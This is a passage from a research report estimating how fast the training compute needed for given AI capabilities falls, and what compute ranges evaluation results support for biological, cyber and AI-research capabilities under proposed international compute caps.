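| 20 | 1.3 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 |

After two years, the first and last rows differ by a factor of 400, partly because researchers disagree and partly because they measure different things.

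### What the estimates measure

The factor of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues measured performance by a model's loss on text, which a scaling law predicts from the number of parameters and training tokens. They treated later models as if they had more parameters and more data than they really had, and estimated how fast those two multipliers grew. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the compute needed for a given loss falls each year by the product of the two growth factors. If each multiplier grew 1.7-fold a year, for example, the compute needed would fall about threefold.

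This estimate covers only pre-training. It also assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date, which Ho has since called clearly false. The 95 percent interval, recalculated on newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study, so its figure mostly predates reasoning models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, replaced loss with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. It models the score as

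capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from more compute when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With a k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The weak point is k, which the researchers could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. A small k means that little of the improvement comes from extra compute and the rest comes from better recipes. The compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year if k is estimated from Llama 2 and by a factor of 20 if it is estimated from Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

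MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures the fall more directly, using scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, it lists the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls about 60-fold. Taking other studies into account, the paper estimates a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

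The individual lines range from a twofold fall a year at one score level to a 30,000-fold fall at another. The steepest line starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and scored in the same band, but used less than a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Algorithmic progress during that week can't explain the gap. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average fall to 44-fold a year but leaves the median at 16-fold, so the median is the safer estimate.

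A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that its method overstates progress, because developers of later models are more likely to have trained them towards the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some compute from training to running. Even so, the commenter's forecast was close to the author's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The commenter expected a model to match its score a year later with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, and the author expected 1.9 × 10²³, a 20-fold reduction.

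The price of running models gives a rough independent check on these estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Without the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the fall was about 3-fold a year, which reflects better algorithms. Running costs need not fall at the same rate as training compute, but this is some evidence against the highest estimates.

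Anson Ho, who worked on both of the earlier estimates, reviewed the field in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, counting post-training, was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He added that this guess might change from day to day.

None of these estimates uses a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the rate depends on the target. In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that a harder target would have shown faster progress, because early models might have needed vast amounts of compute to reach it. The rate for virology troubleshooting or network attacks could therefore be well above or below 10-fold a year.

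### Counting the same gain twice

A catch-up estimate compares finished models, so it includes everything that reduced the later one's training compute, such as architecture, cleaner data, post-training and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute.

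Anyone who combines a catch-up rate with a separate allowance for post-training therefore counts part of the gain twice. For example, between the invented models Alder and Birch, released a year apart, a rises by 0.5, p by 0.3 and e by 0.2. The compute needed falls tenfold, which is what a catch-up study would report. A researcher who then added 0.3 for post-training would project a twentyfold fall.

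Double counting also helps to explain why the published rates look so far apart. Multiplying pre-training progress of 3-fold a year by the roughly tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to early reasoning methods gives about 30-fold for the year in which developers adopted them, which is within the MIRI researcher's range of 16 to 60. But developers could adopt reasoning methods only once, so the high rate continues only if they keep finding gains of similar size.

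The compute data behind the catch-up figures also mostly leave out post-training, so recent models seem to have used less compute than they did. The scores come from each model's highest reasoning setting, so they include some of e. The MIRI researcher's own check shows how much this can matter. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a tenth as much as Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months earlier. It did better on the benchmarks, but wrote about seven times as many tokens.

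### Which rate applies to a cap

Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it does not make a small model more capable than its teacher. The rate of decline to assume when setting a compute cap therefore depends on whether any model already has the capability.

If a regulator wants to stop more developers from acquiring a capability that existing models have, the catch-up rate applies. If no model has the capability yet, the rate of progress at the frontier is a better guide. That rate is harder to measure, because it depends on what a developer would have achieved with far more compute and the methods available at the time. The rates of 3 and 6 are closer to it than the rates of 16 and 60, though the Epoch researchers could exclude distilled models only when the developers had disclosed the distillation.

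### A test on models with known compute

Open-weight models offer a partial check, because outsiders can calculate their training compute. The table compares some of them with closed models, using scores from the autumn 2026 edition of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. These scores differ by about a point from those in earlier editions. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and the top of the gpt-oss-120b range come from MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

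| Model and release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Closed | 1.8–3.4 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Open | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 124.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Open | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | Closed | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 143.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Open | 2.6–5 × 10²⁴ | 140.7 |
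| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.0 |

DeepSeek-V2 scored within two points of GPT-4, well inside the margin of error, fourteen months later and with 18 to 34 times less training compute. This is a 12- to 21-fold fall in compute per year, close to the MIRI researcher's median.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released four months after Claude Opus 4, outscored it with 13 to 53 times less compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall more than a thousandfold a year, which can't be right. DeepSeek-R1, released a month before Grok 3, matched it with about a hundredth of the compute. Gaps of that size reflect differences in how developers use compute, as well as any progress over time.

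Comparing models from a single developer removes some of this. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used about the same compute, and the later one scored 5.3 points higher after eight months. With the k of 0.168 from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tenfold more compute raises the score by about 9 points, so the gain is equivalent to 3.7 times more compute, or about 7-fold a year. The k values for the separate Llama generations give 5- to 14-fold a year. But gpt-oss-120b scored only a point above DeepSeek-R1 with similar compute more than six months later, which suggests almost no progress. A yearly factor of around 10 fits these models about as well as any single number could, but a single pair of models can't establish a yearly factor.

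The comparison stops in 2025 because published compute estimates don't yet cover models like Moonshot's Kimi K3. That open-weight model, released in July 2026, scores 157.3, far above every model in the table.

### How far behind are open models?

A regulator may care less about the rate than about how long a capability stays with the companies that first developed it. The index gives a rough answer:

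| Closed model | Score | First open-weight model to match it | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 7 months |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 9 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 150.9 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 months |

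The frontier rises about 14 points a year and a typical score is uncertain by two or three points, so each lag could be off by a couple of months. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came within a point of o3 in December 2025, a gap smaller than that uncertainty. The lag also reflects both better methods and larger training runs, so it doesn't convert directly into a yearly factor for the fall in compute.

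Scores on general benchmarks may not carry over to dangerous capabilities. Four months after o3's release, OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's biology tests but was behind in hacking. DeepSeek's updated R1, released six weeks after o3, was within a few points of it on the biology tests. This suggests that open models caught up faster in biology than in hacking, at least in 2025.

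### Would a cap slow the progress?

If algorithmic progress depends on large training runs, a cap would slow the fall in C(t) as well as limiting C. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found some support for this dependence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed the period's main innovations one at a time from a small model and could account for less than a tenfold gain, or less than a hundredfold after adding other innovations from the literature.

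They trace most of the difference to scale. In their experiments, the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between parameters and data explain 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. If so, much of what looks like steady invention came from developers using more compute on a few ideas that work better at scale, and a compute cap would stop part of the progress.

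The experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their conclusion to models at about 10²³ FLOP is a long extrapolation. They also left out post-training and didn't test better data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily.

Discovering an idea takes much less compute than exploiting it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, 1/25,000 of the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for one training run. A quarter of the innovations took almost no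 compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations under either a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100 chips. Both limits are far stricter than any cap on training runs under discussion, and he applied them to an actor's whole research budget. A cap on single runs would still let a developer run thousands of small experiments.

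His figures count only the experiments that researchers published, and leave out failures and later tests at larger scale. They also exclude closed developers, who may rely more on big experiments. The compute used for each innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might start to matter then. However, researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and pursue ideas that need less compute.

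### The case for restricting research

If a cap doesn't stop algorithmic progress, the authority has to keep lowering the cap. *The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, argues that this would eventually fail, because a dangerous model would need so little compute that someone could train it on a few unmonitored chips. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method. He concludes that governments that want to hold AI development back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well.

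The draft treaty combines the two. It would allow some training runs under monitoring, but developers could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. MIRI sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, including for existing models. It calls its thresholds a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. The delay before a treaty takes effect, which MIRI expects to be one to two years, makes the gamble larger. After two years of 3-fold annual progress, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with today's algorithms. With 20-fold annual progress, it would be equivalent to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 3 used.

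The allowance for small clusters in MIRI's draft also depends on the rate. MIRI calculates that 16 H100 chips, the most the draft would leave unmonitored, would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming they run at full speed. At 35 percent utilisation, they would need almost six years. But if illicit progress continued at tenfold a year, a capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would take 10²³ a year later, and the same chips could train it in about seven months at 35 percent utilisation.

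Restrictions on research would be much harder to verify than limits on chips. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is feasible only because few people can advance the frontier. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and governments might not let inspectors into classified programmes. The restrictions would also delay useful work, and the authority would have to distinguish research that makes general models more capable from research that improves narrow or safe ones. Most of the detailed argument for these restrictions comes from MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Many people who support reporting thresholds would not accept limits on what scientists may study.

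AI systems that can do the research themselves would weaken the restrictions further, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up this research. The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, so its limits on human researchers would work only as long as those models can't replace the researchers.

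## What compute range do the results support for each capability?

Any range in FLOP needs a date and a definition of the capability. For general models, the published results give both a lower and an upper bound for only one dangerous capability, helping novices with biological weapons, and the upper bound depends on how one interprets a precaution.

### Earlier attempts

Nobody seems to have used evaluation results to estimate and publish a FLOP range for a specific dangerous capability. The closest attempts address somewhat different questions.

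When MIRI set the compute limits in its draft treaty, it considered the scaling-law method, in which developers use small training runs to predict a large model's loss. Those predictions hold only while algorithms and data stay the same, and someone would still have to link the loss to a real ability. MIRI chose 10²⁴ FLOP as a precaution, because the amount of compute at which models become dangerous is unknown.

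Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives an estimate in FLOP, but for AI that could transform the economy. Epoch regards the method's result as an upper bound, so the model multiplies the result's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. For example, 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. The model uses a baseline rate of algorithmic progress of 2.5-fold a year (80 percent interval 1.8 to 6). This rate comes from research on computer vision and is slower than most later estimates for language models.

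*AI and Biological Risk* forecasts dates but gives no FLOP estimates. It predicts that models will help novices obtain and use biological weapons by late 2025, help experts develop novel ones by late 2026, and help novices develop novel ones by early 2028. The first date is a few months after developers began adding safeguards. The second fits less well with Anthropic's determinations, since the company still judged its best models below CB-2 in September 2026, although CB-2 requires more than helping experts.

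*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an authority run a broad set of general capability tests and adjust the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. This would track algorithmic progress without estimating the compute at which dangerous capabilities appear, but the authority would still need some other basis for the initial threshold.

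### Biological help to novices

The estimate starts from four assumptions:

1. Epoch AI's central compute estimates are right.
2. Anthropic used about the same methods to train and test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so a, p and e are equal for the two.
3. A developer's decision to add biological safeguards, or not to, shows whether the model has the capability.
4. The reference methods are those of leading US developers in mid-2025.

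Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and flagged Opus 4, estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but possibly as low as 5 × 10²⁵. OpenAI flagged ChatGPT agent, which is related to o3, a model that probably took less than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The evidence from the two developers therefore overlaps at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

To allow for errors in the compute figures, the lower bound uses the low end of a cleared model's range, and the upper bound uses the high end of a flagged model's range. Sonnet 4 has no published range, but the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic also cleared, starts at 1.1 × 10²⁵. The range for Opus 4 ends at 2 × 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 may have used that much compute and was still below High, but it doesn't raise the lower bound because it lacked the reasoning training of mid-2025 models.

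Anthropic's tests may have missed the capability in its Sonnet models, so the bottom of the range should be lower still. OpenAI tried much harder to bring out the abilities of gpt-oss-120b, which took at least 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and judged it below High. With both allowances, the range is 2.6 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The top of this range is less secure than it looks, because the flags were precautions. Suppose again that the compute needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, and that a cautious developer flags 95 percent of models that have the capability and 60 percent of those that lack it. Anthropic's two decisions would then change the chances as follows:

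| Compute needed with mid-2025 methods (FLOP) | Before the decisions | After clearing Sonnet 4 and flagging Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 11.9% | 25.9% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ | 45.6% | 62.6% |

If these invented rates were right, the capability would probably need more compute than Opus 4 was trained with. If the developer flagged only 10 percent of the models that lack the capability, the chance in the last row would fall to 25 percent. Anthropic hasn't said how often it expects to flag a model unnecessarily, so 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is an upper bound on the compute at which developers took precautions, but models may need more than that to give real help.

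No result gives an upper bound on the training compute at which models provide real help in the laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' study, novices who could use Opus 4 and GPT-5 did not finish the core tasks more often than novices with only the internet. This doesn't show whether the models meet Anthropic's threshold, which concerns people with some technical training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that such people may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

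The written tests give a much firmer bound, but on a much weaker claim. In April 2025, o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, whose original training used at most about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. In mid-2025, beating the average virologist on written tests therefore took at most that much compute, plus the compute OpenAI used for fine-tuning.

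### Moving the biological estimate forward

By the formula C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ, the requirement reaches a lower level C₁ after

t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log r

years. From 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP is a factor of 50. The table starts in July 2025.

| Yearly factor, r | Years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Date | Requirement in December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | Early 2029 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 2.2 | Autumn 2027 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
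| 16 | 1.4 | December 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 | 1.0 | Mid-2026 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives some support to the slow end, listing three estimates of about 3- to 4-fold progress a year, though one measures the price of running models and Epoch AI's covers only pre-training. At the fast end, outliers such as Grok 3 don't fully explain the high rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, since three score levels that exclude them still give 16- to 26-fold a year.

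Open-weight models released in 2026 allow a check on these rates because their parameter and token counts are known. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek claims a gap of only three to six months on reasoning. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months before CAISI's test. If GPT-5 took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute requirement fell about fivefold in eight months, or 12-fold a year. The yearly rate would be 3-fold if GPT-5 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 33-fold if it took 10²⁶.

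These rates leave out V4-Pro's post-training, which could be large. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, by the figures in *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks. Assuming each chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 1 to 20 percent utilisation, that stage took between 6 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth to nearly four times as much as pre-training. If post-training doubled V4-Pro's total, the 12-fold rate would fall to about 4-fold.

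Comparing two DeepSeek models avoids having to guess GPT-5's training compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash performs about as well as the base version of V4-Pro, with 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained both on the same number of tokens, V4.1-Flash used at most 33 percent of V4-Pro's pre-training compute.

The two models are about five months apart, so the rate would be at least 15-fold a year. The benchmarks were DeepSeek's own, and the token count is an assumption.

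Biology test scores alone can't establish how fast the compute requirement is falling. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, scored 47.7 percent on SecureBio's molecular biology test in Reflection's comparison, close to the 48.0 percent that GPT-5's reasoning model scored in August 2025. Measured from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2025, that is a 20-fold fall in nine months, or more than 50-fold a year. But DeepSeek's updated R1, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, had already come within five points of o3 on SecureBio's tests in 2025. Measured from that model, the requirement hardly fell. The written tests never required 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so their scores are weak evidence of how fast the compute needed for real help is falling.

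The open-weight evidence favours a fall of about 10-fold a year, between the 6-fold and 16-fold rows. At that rate, a requirement starting at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 and would reach 10²⁴ in spring 2027. It would have reached 10²⁴ in summer 2026 if it had started at 1.1 × 10²⁵, and would do so in autumn 2027 if it had started at 2 × 10²⁶. The fall could slow at low compute, because Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came while compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year.

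### Cyber

OpenAI could no longer rule out High cyber capability in February 2026, and said in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The date is fairly well known, but the training compute has only an upper bound, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with September 2026 methods. That bound assumes a nine-month training run at a single site.

OpenAI's rule-out for gpt-oss-120b gives a lower bound of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for mid-2025. If the compute required falls 10-fold a year, the bound drops to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by September 2026, which is too low to be useful.

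Narrowing the range would require the training compute of GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra, and OpenAI has published neither. If GPT-5.3-Codex took about as much compute to train as GPT-5, the upper bound for High is at least 60 times too large. Nobody can work out the training compute from test scores either, because the scores change so much with running time.

Open-weight models may eventually provide a better bound. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Moonshot's model in July 2026. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company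 systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its training compute would be an upper bound on the compute needed for that ability, but no estimate of it has been published.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was pre-trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, and UK AISI tested it as a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model. The institutes ranked GLM-5.2 first as of June 2026, and GLM-5.2 averaged only 11 steps on The Last Ones. With DeepSeek's methods, about 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training was therefore probably not enough to finish The Last Ones reliably, though OpenAI or Anthropic might manage it with less.

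### Automated AI research and the higher biological threshold

No developer has announced a model that can replace its researchers, or one above Anthropic's higher biological threshold. The results therefore support only a lower bound on the training compute for each of these capabilities.

Anthropic ruled out the higher biological threshold, then called CBRN-4, for Opus 4. The low end of that model's compute range therefore gives a lower bound of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with mid-2025 methods. The same bound applies to automated research, because in November 2025 Anthropic's employees did not think that even Opus 4.5, a stronger model, could replace an entry-level researcher. If Grok 4 also lacked these capabilities, both bounds would rise to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only for xAI's methods, which seem to have used compute less efficiently.

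These bounds weaken with time. If they fall 10-fold a year, a bound of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in May 2025 becomes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026. The September 2026 rule-outs would restore the original figure if Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 with at least as much compute as Opus 4. That seems likely but is undocumented, and a better model can take less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did.

The bounds also depend on how each capability is defined. A model that can help an expert team but not replace its best specialists might need less compute. If the threshold for AI research is doubling a company's research speed, which Anthropic seems to have been close to in autumn 2026, then 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer a safe lower bound.

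### Biological design models

Specialised models need a separate, much lower range, from about 10²² FLOP (AlphaFold's training compute) to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Evo 2's). *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) concluded that such tools need orders of magnitude less compute than leading language models. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP for its mid-2025 list and found none.

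The range covers models with useful abilities, such as predicting a protein's shape or designing one that works. Nobody has published a dangerous-capability determination for these models that would justify treating the range as bounds on harm. More compute also doesn't reliably make a model more useful for misuse. Evo 2 performed poorly on human viruses because its developers had left related data out of its training. NTI reports that biological foundation models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations, and that purpose-built tools beat them on specific tasks. Models in the lower part of the range may therefore matter as much as those at the top.

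### The combined ranges

| Capability | Earliest evidence | Lower bound (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) | Date of reference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the average virologist on written questions | GPT-4o, May 2024 | None | 5 × 10²⁴ | Mid-2025 | High, but only for the tests |
| Helping novices with biological weapons, judged by developers' precautions | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Mid-2025 | Low to moderate |
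| Helping novices, shown in a laboratory | None | None | None | Mid-2025 | No estimate |
| High or Critical cyber capability | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026, as a precaution; GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None that is still useful | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | September 2026 | High for the date, low for the compute |
| Replacing AI researchers | None | 5 × 10²⁵ | None | Mid-2025 | Moderate |
| Higher biological threshold | None | 5 × 10²⁵ | None | Mid-2025 | Moderate |
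| Useful biological design | AlphaFold | None; smallest example 1.5 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2025 | Moderate for usefulness, very low for danger |

For help to novices, yearly factors of 3 and 60 give compute requirements for December 2026 that differ by a factor of nearly 70, while the error in the compute figures spans a factor of about 20. Whether the tests measure real help matters more than either, because that uncertainty leaves the range with no upper limit. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability, and that the cyber threshold was better defined. The main problem for cyber is therefore different, and better disclosure could fix it.

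| Capability | Widens the range most | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices with biological weapons | Whether tests and precautions reflect real help | Rate of algorithmic progress since mid-2025 | Errors in compute estimates |
| High or Critical cyber capability | Undisclosed training compute | Elicitation, especially running time | Which defences the model must defeat |
| Replacing AI researchers | No model known to have the capability | Undisclosed compute of 2026 models | Definition of the threshold |
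| Higher biological threshold | No model known to have the capability | Undisclosed compute of 2026 models | Reliance on a few experts' judgement |
| Biological design | No published determination of danger | Which sequences the model trained on | Errors in compute estimates |

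## What do the estimates imply for choosing the capability a compute cap should prevent?

Proposals for an international compute cap range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, only four of which name a figure. MIRI's draft treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³. The comparison lists *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* as setting a strict limit of 10²⁵. That white paper mentions the figure only as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap co-wrote it, so his reading is probably right. Two other proposals from 2025, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, forbid runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence from 10²⁵.

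These last two proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10¹⁹ operations per second, about the rated speed of 10,000 H100 chips, and it may be stricter than their compute cap. If the limit applies to all the chips working on a run, a nine-month run could reach about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed and 8 × 10²⁵ at 35 percent utilisation. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, which would allow nearly 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time at 35 percent utilisation.

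The compute thresholds in existing laws aren't caps. A developer may exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if it tests the model and reports incidents, and the revoked US executive order required only reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model.

The next table compares the compute needed for each capability as of December 2026 with these levels, assuming that the requirement falls about tenfold a year. For help to novices, the table uses the point at which developers took precautions, because no estimate exists for help shown in a laboratory.

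| Level (FLOP) | Rule at that level | Probably below it | Near it, or on either side | Probably above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's strict limit | Outscoring virologists on written tests | Helping novices with biological weapons; High and Critical cyber | Replacing AI researchers; higher biological threshold |
| 10²⁵ | White paper's strict limit; EU duties; licences in two proposals | The above, and helping novices | High and Critical cyber; replacing AI researchers; higher biological threshold | None |
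| 10²⁶ | Former US reporting threshold | The same, and perhaps High cyber | Critical cyber; replacing AI researchers; higher biological threshold | None |
| 10²⁷ | Strict limit of Miotti and colleagues and of Aguirre | The same, and probably High cyber | Critical cyber; replacing AI researchers; higher biological threshold | None |

Only the 10²⁴ row has an entry in the last column. For both capabilities, the bound from Anthropic's 2025 rule-outs falls to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, only slightly above that cap. If Claude Opus 5.5 took at least as much compute as Claude Opus 4, the bound would be about 3 × 10²⁵, and the entry would also hold for a cap of 10²⁵. A cap of 10²⁷ would have allowed every general model with a published compute estimate. It might still prevent capabilities more dangerous than those of today's models, but no evaluation result supports that claim.

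### Seen and unseen capabilities

A regulator can aim a compute cap at a capability that models already have or at one that no model has yet. If models already have the capability, researchers can estimate, at least roughly, the training compute at which it appears, but it is too late to prevent it altogether.

Help for novices with biological weapons is the clearest case. MIRI would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including those above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no authority can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A cap aimed at this capability would therefore only stop more developers from training new models that have it. That could still be useful, but the authority would have to keep lowering the cap, because the central estimate of the training compute needed falls from about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 to 2 × 10²³ a year later, less than GPT-3 used.

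Critical cyber capability is a better target, because only closed models are known to have it. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model that government institutes have tested on simulated networks, falls far short of it. A cap might keep the capability from spreading further. The authority would need to know GPT-6 Astra's training compute, which OpenAI could disclose in confidence. That figure would replace the very loose upper bound of about 10²⁸ FLOP.

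For a capability that no model has yet shown, the data give only a lower bound on the training compute it needs. A cap at that bound would probably prevent the capability, but it might also forbid models that use a thousand times less compute than the capability needs, and the data could not show whether it did. The bound also falls every year unless developers publish new evaluations that rule out the capability, along with the training compute of the models they tested.

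The ability to replace AI researchers is a particularly important target because models that had it would speed up algorithmic progress, so the compute needed for every other capability would fall faster. MIRI adds that if such models were widespread, limits on research would be harder to verify. Scher and colleagues aim to stop development before systems that can automate AI research exist. However, partial automation comes earlier. Anthropic seems to have been close to doubling its research speed in autumn 2026 with models that it judged unable to replace its staff, so a cap that prevented only full replacement might leave much of the acceleration in place.

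MIRI also distinguishes between preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and preventing any advance beyond today's best models. Someone worried about job losses might want the second, since even modest improvements could affect employment. MIRI's goal is to prevent superintelligence, but it recommends a cap that would initially prevent any advance, because it doesn't know how far today's best models are from superintelligence.

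### The case for a wide margin

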